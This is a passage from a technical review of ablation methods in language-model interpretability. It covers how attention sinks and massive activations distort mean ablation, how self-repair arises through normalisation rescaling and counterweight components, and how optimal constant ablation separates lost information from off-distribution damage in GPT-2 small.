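| First token, normal run | 2,557 | 55 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary token, normal run | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Any token, average over 16 positions | 160 | 54 | 0.17 |
| Any token, average over 128 positions | 20 | 32 | 0.81 |
| Any token, average over 4,096 positions | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

When the mean is taken over 16 positions, mean ablation mostly damages ordinary tokens. After RMSNorm, they are almost identical to the sink, and their own content shrinks to about a sixth of its usual size. The next block still receives a nearly normal input for the first token, but that token's vector is only about a sixteenth as long, so later blocks can change its direction more easily. With 4,096 positions, ordinary tokens hardly change, but the first token loses its extreme value almost completely.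 For that token, mean ablation is nearly the same as setting the massive activations to zero, which ruined LLaMA2-7B.

The attention scores change too. In the earlier example, the sink scored 1 and ordinary tokens scored −5. For a fixed query, a token's score is a linear function of its normalised vector, so the table gives a rough estimate of the new scores. With 128 tokens, each scores about 0.59 × 1 + 0.81 × (−5) = −3.5, if the first token's other coordinates behave like those of an ordinary token. With equal scores, the first token's share of the last token's attention falls from 76% to 1/128, or 0.8%. In practice the query also changes, because the replacement alters the vector it is computed from.

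When attention moves off the sink, a head can add content that it would normally leave out. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured the value vectors from which heads build their output in a robot-control model that processes images and text. In one early layer, the value vector of the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. Heads that lose their sink in long prompts would therefore read more from ordinary tokens, but heads may read too little in very short prompts, where every token resembles the sink.

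No published study appears to have measured this contamination directly, for example by running the same ablation with and without sink tokens in the average. The size of the effect on a model's loss is therefore unknown.

### Prompt length and a second sink

When prompts differ in length, the result also depends on how the researcher averages. If half the prompts have 16 tokens and half have 128, pooling all the tokens gives 2,557/72, or about 36, because the average prompt has 72 tokens. Averaging within each prompt first, then averaging the results, gives about 90, because the short prompts count as much as the long ones.

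LLaMA2-7B usually has a second sink at the first full stop or newline. In one short text, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio between the first two is nearly the same as between the last two, which suggests that the smaller pair belongs to the second sink. The MLP block produces these values by multiplying a squared number by a constant, so they should have the same signs at both sinks and add up in the average. Including a second value of 802 raises the contamination to about 210 for 16 positions, 26 for 128 and 0.8 for 4,096. A second sink as large as the first would double the original figures.

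### Which components are affected

Averages of the whole residual stream contain the extreme values in every layer between the block that writes them and the block that cancels them. This contamination matters mainly when researchers overwrite selected positions or directions, since overwriting the whole stream at every position would erase the text anyway. It can be worse than in the table, because averaging shortens the ordinary part of the vector.

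Among the MLP blocks, the one that writes the extreme value is the most affected. The block that cancels this value near the end of LLaMA2-7B causes an error of the opposite sign. Its output at the first token is about −2,557 in the main coordinate, so averaging it over 16 positions adds about −160 to every ordinary token shortly before the model makes its predictions. The blocks in between typically write at most a hundredth as much to this coordinate, so they contribute no more than about 1.6 to an average over 16 positions.

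Averages of attention-head outputs are usually much less affected. A head's output at the first token depends only on that token's value vector, which is often small. If one of 16 vectors is near zero, the average is about 6% too short. Replacing a head's output at the first token with the average can still do harm in the earliest layers, where heads help turn that token towards the direction that triggers the massive activation. Because the MLP block squares the token's component in that direction, halving the component would reduce the massive activation to a quarter.

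Attention can also produce the large values. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) attributes the largest growth in the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium to attention in layer 3, where it rises from about 500 to 3,600. Including the first token could therefore skew an average of that layer's attention output, as it can for the MLP block in LLaMA2-7B.

At later positions, a head's average output includes the nearly constant vector that the head reads from the sink. Li and Subramani found that only three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks. One of these heads gave the BOS token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Zeroing such a head may harm the model's performance mainly by removing this nearly constant vector.

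Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so averaged attention patterns contain no extreme values, but they can still put the sink in the wrong place. Adler and colleagues average attention by the types of the two tokens involved, so a word has the same average whether it opens a text or comes later. Suppose a word receives 70% of attention as the first token and 1% elsewhere, and 5% of its occurrences are first tokens. Its average is then about 4%, far too low for the first position and about four times too high everywhere else. A BOS token mostly avoids this problem because it has its own type. Adler and colleagues include the outlier dimensions in their main results but show that excluding these dimensions improves their predictions.

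### Ways to avoid the contamination

| Method | Effect on ordinary tokens | Effect on sink tokens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude sinks from the average and leave them unablated | no contamination | none | information at the sinks survives |
| Average each position separately | no contamination from a sink at a fixed position | a sink at a fixed position keeps its mean value | needs more prompts and preserves information about position |
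| Average sinks and ordinary tokens separately | no contamination | sinks keep their mean values | the researcher has to identify the sinks |
| Use a median or trimmed mean | little contamination | sinks lose their extreme values | fixes only half the problem |

The first token can safely be left unablated if it is the same marker in every text. Li and Janson do this in their experiments because the marker's activations are constant and carry no information about the input. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) also never ablates the BOS token, on the grounds that doing so would mainly measure damage to the attention sink. When it correlates activations with properties of a text, it excludes both BOS and padding from the pooled activations. If the first token is an ordinary word, however, leaving it unablated preserves whatever the component computes about that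 word. The method also cannot show what a component does at the sink.

Li and Janson calculate a separate mean for each of the other positions, using 20,000 samples. Separate means need more data than a mean pooled over positions. With 100 prompts of 128 tokens, each comes from 100 activations instead of 12,800, so its sampling error is about 11 times as large if the activations are independent. Separate means also preserve information about position, so in a fixed template the mean at the fifth token can still show that a name belongs there.

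Position-specific means do not work for a second sink whose position varies between prompts. Suppose the first full stop is the eighth token in 10% of the prompts and has a massive activation of 802. The mean at that position is then about 80, which is far too high for the other 90% of prompts and far too low for the 10% with the sink there.

Li and Subramani also average by position when they use mean ablation. But if a prompt is longer than every prompt in the reference set, they use the mean over all positions for the extra tokens, which can bring the contamination back. This probably affects few tokens. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from mean ablation and zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Position-specific means preserve the BOS token's values while zeros remove them, so the agreement suggests that damage to the sink did not determine their main results. The agreement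 could also arise because replacing so many MLP blocks does similar damage with either method.

Owen and colleagues used separate means for first and later tokens, but only for massive activations, and they have published their code. The same approach works for whole components, with a third mean for ordinary tokens. But a single mean for later sinks may not fit all of them, as may have happened in Gemma-3-12B.

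A median is easy to calculate, and one extreme value in 16 hardly changes it. A trimmed mean also works if it discards enough values, which for two sinks in a 16-token prompt means at least two from the sinks' end of the range. But if the experimenter writes either result at every position, the first token's value still falls from 2,557 to roughly an ordinary one. The experimenter therefore also has to leave the sinks unablated or give them their own replacement.

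Averaging over selected tokens has the same limitation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* calculates its mean from the last tokens of sentences, which keeps the first token out of the average. But an experimenter who uses such a mean to replace the activation at every position still overwrites the first token's activation.

In code, a single argument can determine which of these methods is used. Activations often form an array indexed by prompt, position and coordinate. Averaging over prompts gives one vector per position, while averaging over prompts and positions gives the single contaminated vector. Researchers who use a library's mean-ablation function should check which average it computes and whether it excludes the first token.

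### Finding the sink tokens

Not every tokenizer adds a BOS token, and adding one can change which tokens become sinks. Oh and colleagues found that when LLaMA2-7B's input starts with a BOS token, that token develops massive activations and the first word no longer does, though the first full stop still does. A BOS token placed after the first full stop does not develop them.

However, when *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the token at position 16 in three other models, attention sinks appeared both at the start of the text and at position 16. Excluding only the first token would have left the sink at position 16 in the average.

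Training affects whether a model forms an attention sink without a BOS token. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with BOS always in first position loses its sink when the token is missing, and performs much worse. A model trained without BOS forms a slightly weaker sink at whichever token comes first. But *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this does not hold for every model. The paper measured the percentage of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention. Removing BOS lowered this from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B. From Llama's third layer onwards it stayed at about 95%, because the model had rebuilt the sink at the first word.

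Researchers should therefore use the same BOS setting when they calculate means and when they run ablations. Otherwise they may replace an ordinary first word's activation with a mean calculated from a sink token, or the reverse.

Padding can also move the sink. Software adds padding tokens to shorter texts so that it can process texts of different lengths together. If the padding comes first, the first real token is no longer at position 0. Suppose half the prompts have five padding tokens on the left and half have none. Averaging by array position then mixes sinks with ordinary tokens at position 5, and the mean there is about 1,280. Padding on the right leaves the sink in place but adds meaningless activations to the average. Researchers can avoid both problems by excluding padding and counting positions from the first real token.

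A more general method is to look for tokens with unusually large norms. This also works for image models such as CLIP and DINOv2, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at different patches in different images. The researcher has to search every layer they plan to ablate. In Gemma-7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS token has a large norm from the start, while the other tokens' norms shrink and later grow again.

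A search by norm misses sinks that attract attention without extreme activations. These sinks hardly distort an average, but overwriting them can still disrupt attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* identifies sinks by the attention each token receives, averaged over layers, heads and all later tokens. This method can find the sinks that a norm search misses, but it requires saving the attention weights, which takes a lot of memory for long texts.

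### Whether newer models still need these precautions

Some recent models change attention in ways that could make sinks unnecessary. A standard attention head has to distribute all of its attention, even when no token is useful. Gated attention multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the head can add almost nothing. A learned sink term takes up part of the attention without belonging to any token.

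Gating can greatly reduce massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a largest value of 17,536 in the ordinary version of Pythia-410M and 378 in a gated version. One value that large would add about 137 to a mean over 128 positions in the ordinary model, and about 3 in the gated model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gates controlled by the current representation almost eliminated massive activations and greatly weakened sinks, but gates that depended only on a token's position or its original embedding left strong sinks in place.

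Massive activations can shrink while sinks remain, as in the models with altered normalisation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that a gate reduced the average largest hidden value from 74.9 to 36.2, but the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. This is weak evidence about large models, because the models tested had about one million parameters and the first token's share in the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% between training runs. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686. In an earlier 15-billion-parameter model that the paper cites, the average gate value was 0.116, and gating reduced the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%.

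Owen and colleagues provide better evidence from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained with a different function in place of normalisation. Its largest activation was 47 instead of 1,416, but attention still concentrated, less strongly, on a few tokens. An average over positions in such a model would be only slightly contaminated, but overwriting the sink could still do harm.

Learned sink terms are less reliable than gates at removing massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B, which has such a term in every head, still has massive activations at the BOS token. Sun, Chen and colleagues removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 by giving each head an extra learned key and value. The same change didn't remove them from the Llama model that Owen and colleagues tested, where the largest activation was 1,512, slightly higher than without it.

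Researchers should therefore still take precautions with Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss models, and they should check gated models too. The hybrid-attention study found massive activations in all 12 released models it examined, from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, even though Qwen3.5 has gates in its full-attention layers. In these hybrids, the activations peak just before each full-attention layer, so an average from one layer may be much more contaminated than one from the next.

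Rizwan and colleagues note that the technical report for Kimi K3, which combines linear attention with gated full attention, gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Researchers can check such a model directly by dividing its largest activation by the average prompt length and comparing the result with the ordinary variation in the same coordinate. A small result rules out contamination of ordinary tokens but not damage to the sink, so they also need to measure attention to the token with that activation.

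## Tracking the change through later layers

A replacement can look normal where the experimenter inserts it but still put a later layer in a state that layer never reaches naturally. For example, a neuron that responds only when two heads disagree may be inactive on every natural input, but resampling one head can activate it.

Conversely, an unnatural replacement can leave later layers in an ordinary state if they are insensitive to the directions in which it differs from natural activations. Checking only the overwritten activation therefore misses some harmful ablations and flags some harmless ones.

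### What to record at each layer

The procedure runs the network twice on each input, once normally and once with the ablation, and saves the residual stream from each run after every later layer. In the table, h is the normal stream at one layer and h̃ is the ablated one. The next normalisation divides h by S and h̃ by S̃. One head's attention weights are w in the normal run and w̃ in the ablated run.

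| Record | Formula | Natural baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | ‖h̃ − h‖ / ‖h‖ | the same distance between normal runs on two different inputs |
| Typicality | percentile of h̃ among held-out natural activations from that layer | percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 |
| Normalisation scale | S / S̃ | the same ratio between two normal runs |
| Attention shift | ½ Σⱼ \|w̃ⱼ − wⱼ\| | the same shift between two inputs built on one template |

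A change in later activations is evidence of an off-distribution state only if they become less typical of normal runs. Distance from the same input's normal run is not enough, because later layers should compute something different if the ablation deleted information they use. In the extreme case, replacing the whole stream at every position with another input's stream makes the distance as large as that between any two inputs, but every later activation is still natural.

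Even that sign can be misleading. A network that has lost information about a name should be uncertain about it, and this uncertainty will look atypical if the name is obvious in every reference input. The reference sample should therefore include inputs on which the intact model is uncertain.

Relative distance can also fall without any repair. Each block adds its output F to the stream, so a difference d between the two runs becomes

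d′ = d + F(h + d) − F(h)

If the difference doesn't affect a block's output, d stays the same even as the stream grows. For example, a change of length 5 is 10% of a stream of length 50 but only 2.5% of a later stream of length 200. Recording the absolute distance as well shows whether later blocks removed the change or the stream just grew larger relative to it.

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) measured this kind of drift in image classifiers, comparing random noise with adversarial noise (designed to cause a mistake) of the same size. In the early stages of the network, both mostly grew from layer to layer, and the adversarial noise grew faster. Two changes that start at the same size can therefore end up very different in size.

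Drift can also predict failure. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted or replaced parts of prompts and measured the cosine between activations in the damaged and normal runs. In small attention-only transformers, this cosine separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary language models, classifiers that used the whole activation detected information that the cosine missed. Because these experiments changed only the input text and overwrote nothing inside the network, they show that drift is correlated with failure, but lost information would also produce that correlation.

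Garg and Beck also applied a fraction α of each change and compared the effect on the correct token's score with a straight-line prediction from the slope at the normal activation. The prediction error was about twice as large for failed examples as for repaired ones at α = 0.25, and four to eight times as large at α = 1, depending on the analysis. It is easy to vary α in the same way between a normal activation and its replacement. A sharp bend in the resulting curve would show where later layers start to respond differently.

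### Attention under noise and under token swaps

Zhang and Nanda used attention patterns to examine what Gaussian noise does to GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. They either added noise to the embedding of the second "John" or replaced that name with "Mary", which leaves the sentence valid but changes the answer to John. In this task, *name mover* heads copy whichever name they attend to.

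On 500 normal prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the token swap, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. After the noise, the heads put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. The split is weak evidence of disruption, because losing the information about which name occurred twice should by itself make a head divide its attention about equally.

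The restoration experiment is more informative. The *S-Inhibition* heads, another group, largely determine what the name movers do. Restoring these heads' normal values in the swapped run fully restored the model's preference for the original answer (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery). Doing the same in the noisy run produced a recovery of only 0.49, and the name movers' attention stayed abnormal. So the noise also affected the name movers by some other route. It may have sent them incoherent signals or deleted information that the swap preserves, such as the fact that a name is in that position.

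The choice between noise and swaps also changed which heads appeared important, by every measure of performance that Zhang and Nanda tried. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave the more concentrated result, so noise does not always exaggerate. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable partner token exists.

### How removing one component rescales the rest

Normalisation can change the output even when no later head or MLP block responds to the ablation. After the last block, the model divides the final stream r by S and takes the dot product with a vector u for each token. The result is the token's score, or logit. Ignoring learned constants, the logit is r·u/S, and the part that comes straight from one head's output is that head's *direct effect*. Suppose an ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, its direct effect by ΔDE = ΔH·u/S, and the divisor from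 S to S′. Then

new logit = (r + ΔH)·u / S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* as Δlogit − ΔDE, the part of the expected drop in the logit that does not occur.

The divisor usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point partly the same way as the stream. Let the stream have length 100 and the head's output length 5, with a cosine of 0.4 between them. Removing the output leaves a squared length of 10,000 − 400 + 25 = 9,625, so the new length is 98.1 and S/S′ is about 1.02. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, then

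Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling offsets 38% of the loss. If the head's direct effect were only 0.1, the logit would rise by about 0.1, and the head would look harmful.

This kind of repair multiplies all the logits by the same number, which makes the model more confident in the answer it already ranked highest but restores no information. The same rescaling increases the loss when that answer is wrong. The repair also doesn't require an unnatural state, since a 2% change in the divisor may be well within the variation between ordinary inputs.

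Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect had been to increase it. Attention and MLP blocks run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation follows these heads, and it must have caused the rise.

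Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across models and many layers, rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They rightly present this as a rough indication, since the estimate covers only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and caps each token's share between 0 and 100%. If seven of ten tokens had shares of 0% and the other three had shares of 500%, the average would be 30% with capping and 150% without it. In places they also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and later parts make up 0.6, including 0.3 from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect and half of the self-repair.

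They suggest avoiding zeros or freezing the normalisation divisor at its normal value during an ablation. Freezing isolates the effect of rescaling, but later blocks then receive vectors slightly shorter or longer than normalisation would produce.

### Opposition that an ablation releases

Much of the remaining self-repair comes from components that normally cancel part of the ablated component's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure* and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, and the total self-repair varied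 so much between tokens that Rushing and Nanda doubted any single explanation would cover it.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that one does. They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether short statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. A deletion tests such a neuron at a single value, so it cannot distinguish a later component that switches on in an emergency from one that always responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the neuron's value in steps. They call its position on their scale from +1 (normal) to −1 (the opposite statement's value) the *dose*:

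λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

Here v is the replacement value, a(x) is the neuron's activation on the current statement, and a(x′) is its activation on the matched statement. Δ here is a difference between activations, not the ablation loss gap. The formula gives the position of each common ablation.

| Replacement | Dose | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −1 | a full reversal for every pair |
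| Zero | 2m / Δ | neutral only if the midpoint m is zero |
| Mean ā | 2(m − ā) / Δ | neutral on average for a balanced reference set, but as far out as 5.1 for some pairs |
| Resample from balanced task prompts | near +1 or near −1 | half the draws change little and half reverse the signal |
| Resample from general text | 2(m − b) / Δ on average, where b is the neuron's mean on such text | much like zero plus noise if b is near zero |

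As in the earlier example, mean ablation overshoots when the two statements produce nearly the same activation, which makes Δ small.

To measure a later component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues held the main neurons at that dose and gave the later component the value it takes on the matched statement, with the main neurons there at the mirror-image dose. The contribution E is the amount by which this lowers the model's preference for the correct verdict. Between −1 and +1, it followed roughly a straight line:

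E(λ) = own + γλ

The term *own* is a component's contribution when the main neurons are neutral, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, because its contribution rises as the main signal weakens, and one with a positive γ is a *relay*. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions are weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth.

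For example, one neuron in the Qwen model has fitted values of own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. In the normal run it contributes −2.95, so it works against the correct verdict. At a neutral dose it contributes −1.79, so it still opposes the verdict, but less strongly. An ablation study would count this gain of 1.16 as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent repair is a fixed opposition, present before any ablation, that weakens when its target weakens.

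They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but not that it is straight. Joining the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points did even better. The response levels off beyond −1, so the law does not cover ablations that overshoot.

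The pattern also held for most components tested in GPT-2 small's name task. Seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could affect had a straight-line response, and all seven were counterweights. An eighth had a curved response, which became straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the head that passed it most of the signal.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same task and describes the later heads as dormant backups. Removing the three main name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does preserve the answer.

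These results fit a response that was already active at least as well as one that lay dormant until the ablation. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as more main heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues concede that a component with no response in the normal range could still switch on after an ablation, and that their experiments don't rule this out elsewhere.

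A component that counteracts another's output responds to a weaker signal after ablation just as it would on ordinary inputs, so self-repair is not a sign of an off-distribution state.

### Why the estimates of rescaling differ

Ahmad and colleagues also estimated that the final normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the counterweights' response. The studies calculate their percentages from different quantities, so this does not contradict the earlier 30%.

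| | Rushing and Nanda | Gong and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | resampling one head | removing three heads | moving one or two neurons towards the opposite value and beyond |
| Rescaling as a share of | the head's direct effect | the growth in importance of the backup heads | the change in one later neuron's contribution |
| Estimate | around 30% on average | about 20% | at most 4.5% |

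Much of the gap arises because Rushing and Nanda count the effect of rescaling on everything in the final stream, while Ahmad and colleagues count its effect on one component at a time. In the example above, rescaling a logit of 10 by 2% adds 0.2, which is 40% of a direct effect of 0.5. The same 2% changes the contribution of a single counterweight from −1 to −1.02, which is the wrong direction for repair. If that contribution also rises by 0.5 because the main signal has weakened, rescaling explains none of the rise.

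The interventions also change the normalisation divisor differently. Deleting a head usually shortens the stream, while replacing a neuron's value with a larger one of the opposite kind lengthens it at high doses. For true statements in the Qwen model, S/S′ fell to 0.89 at the most extreme dose, so normalisation weakened every later contribution instead of amplifying it. Ahmad and colleagues state that their check does not apply to deletions, where rescaling does occur and researchers have to control for it.

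Their 4.5% is also a maximum over three neurons, each from a different model, at a dose of −7. Within the natural range, the largest share was 0.6%. Their stronger argument is that several counterweights went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign.

The estimate of about 20% comes from the freezing experiment, in which Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the divisors fixed at their normal values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Other heads lost more, so the backup heads stood out more clearly. For deletions, rescaling is therefore large enough to distort measurements but too small to account for most of the backup heads' growth.

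### Changes of equal length

Comparing the ablation with other changes of the same length is another way to separate the size of a change from its content. Later layers respond very differently to these changes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes two examples involving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lindsey found that removing one learned feature from an activation harmed the model much more than doubling it, although both move the activation equally far in opposite directions. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original.

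Gurnee's comparison may have made SAE errors seem unusually damaging because its random baseline was too weak. Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated it with a better choice of random directions, and the errors were no longer unusually damaging. Purely random noise spreads over every direction, including many that later layers hardly use. SAE errors are far from random, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector.

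An ablation that harms the network more than random noise of the same length may have deleted information, or may have moved the activation in a direction that later layers use. The second possibility makes plain random noise a weak control.

The length of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does, because networks absorb many small changes. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted in *Interim research report* (2024) that real activations sit on *plateaus*, where a small push in any direction barely alters the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found such regions, with sharp borders where the output changes quickly. The regions became clearer with more training and in larger models.

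Sharp changes also occur between natural activations. Shinkle and Heimersheim, in *Activation plateaus* (2025), moved gradually from one input's activation to another's and often saw almost no effect for most of the way and then a sudden jump. A bend in the response to a partial ablation is therefore not enough to show that the replacement is unnatural.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) compares changes more strictly by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. It notes that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. A researcher who measures drift only in the layer after an ablation may therefore overstate how much of that drift reaches the output.

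Whether a network absorbs a change can also depend on how far its computation has progressed. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) studied models that apply the same step repeatedly, and disturbed their state by a ten-thousandth of its length. In models that had finished computing, random disturbances shrank the most and disturbances along natural directions shrank less. Disturbances along one sensitive direction first grew more than sixfold, and were typically still about twice their original size after 16 steps. In models that were still computing, every kind of disturbance grew about 4,000-fold, to a size comparable to that of the state.

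Plateaus suggest another way to check an ablated state. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* built artificial activations from SAE features and found that they lacked the plateaus around real activations, even though they had passed a different test of how the model responds to them. A researcher could push an ablated stream slightly in several directions and compare the response with how natural streams respond. An unusually strong response would suggest that the state is off-distribution. However, activations near the border of a natural region are also sensitive, so the comparison needs to include the full range of natural responses, not just their average.

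## Comparing replacement values that carry equally little information

Measurements of an ablated state can show that it is unusual, but not how much of the damage its unusualness causes. To find out, a researcher can ablate the same component twice, using two different replacement values that don't depend on the input. Both ablations remove all the component's information about the input, so if the first raises the loss by 5 and the second by 1, lost information can explain at most 1 of the 5. The other 4 come from the first value's effect on later layers.

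This comparison doesn't require deciding which activations count as natural. Replacing massive activations first with zeros and then with means was one example. Li and Janson go further and look for the value that does the least damage of all.

### The constant with the lowest loss

Let X be an input drawn from the task's prompts, M(X) the intact model's output, and M(X, a) the output when component A has the value a. The loss L measures how far one output is from another. In a total ablation, the replacement value V may be fixed or random, but it must be independent of X. Its ablation loss gap is

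Δ = E[L(M(X, V), M(X))]

Optimal ablation writes the same value a* for every input, namely the constant with the lowest average loss:

a* = argminₐ g(a), where g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than Δ_opt. Since V is independent of X, the distribution of X is the same whatever value V takes, so the average loss when V equals a is g(a). The gap is therefore the average of g over the values that V takes, Δ = E[g(V)]. An average of g cannot be lower than its lowest value, g(a*), so Δ ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt.

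The difference Δ − Δ_opt is then entirely due to spoofing. Δ_opt is an upper bound on the damage from deletion, because even the best constant may cause a little spoofing. If every output of a component indicates something definite, there may be no value that later layers process as "unknown".

The proof fails if V depends on X. For instance, replacing an activation with itself gives a gap of zero but removes no information. Adding Gaussian noise causes a milder form of this problem. When Li and Janson hid the subjects of factual prompts from GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the best constant. The larger drop with the constant is not evidence of spoofing, because the noise left some information about the subject in place.

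### A component with two values

Suppose that a component takes the values 9 and 11 equally often and that the model's output is this value minus 10, so either −1 or 1. With squared error as the loss, writing a constant a gives

g(a) = ½(a − 9)² + ½(a − 11)² = 1 + (a − 10)²

For any constant a, the loss is 1 + (a − 10)². The 1 comes from losing the information about which value the component had. The (a − 10)² term is spoofing, which is 0 for a = 10 and 100 for a = 0. Resampling gives the right value half the time and is off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2, half of which is spoofing.

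In the table, the last column uses the same component in a model whose output is (A − 10)².

| Replacement | Value written | Loss if the output is A − 10 | Loss if the output is (A − 10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 | 9,801 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Best constant | 10 in the first model, 9 or 11 in the second | 1 | 0 |

In the second model, the output is 1 for both natural values, so the component carries no information that the model needs. Mean ablation still does damage, all of it from spoofing, while resampling does none, so neither method is less damaging in general.

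The mean was the best constant in the first model because the output depended linearly on the component. Li and Janson show that the mean is best for any such model under squared-error loss, as long as the way the output depends on the component doesn't vary with the component's value. They describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

### Searching by gradient descent

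Real networks have no formula for a*, so Li and Janson find a constant by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean on the task, adjust the constant slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of prompts, and repeat with new prompts. The model's weights stay fixed.

For an attention head, they adjust the vector that enters the head's output matrix, not the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, these vectors have 64 and 768 numbers respectively. The constant therefore cannot add anything to the residual stream in directions that the head never uses. When they ablate single components, they use a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. Without this sharing, if only one prompt reached the last position, the "mean" there would be that prompt's own activation and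 would identify the prompt.

The search can miss the best constant. In the second model above, the slope of the loss is zero at a = 10, so gradient descent that starts at the mean stays there, although it would reach 11 if it started at 10.1. A missed optimum makes the estimated ceiling on deletion too high, but the comparison is still valid because it works with any two total ablations.

### How much of the gap was spoofing in GPT-2 small

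Li and Janson tested six methods on the name-completion task from the noise experiments, known as *indirect object identification*. They ablated each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small separately. For counterfactual ablation, they took the replacement values from the same sentence with different names, chosen at random.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
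|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounts for at least 89% of the gap from zero ablation, 82% of the gap from resample ablation and 67% of the gap from mean ablation. Even mean ablation, which many researchers regard as the careful choice, mostly measured effects other than lost information on this task.

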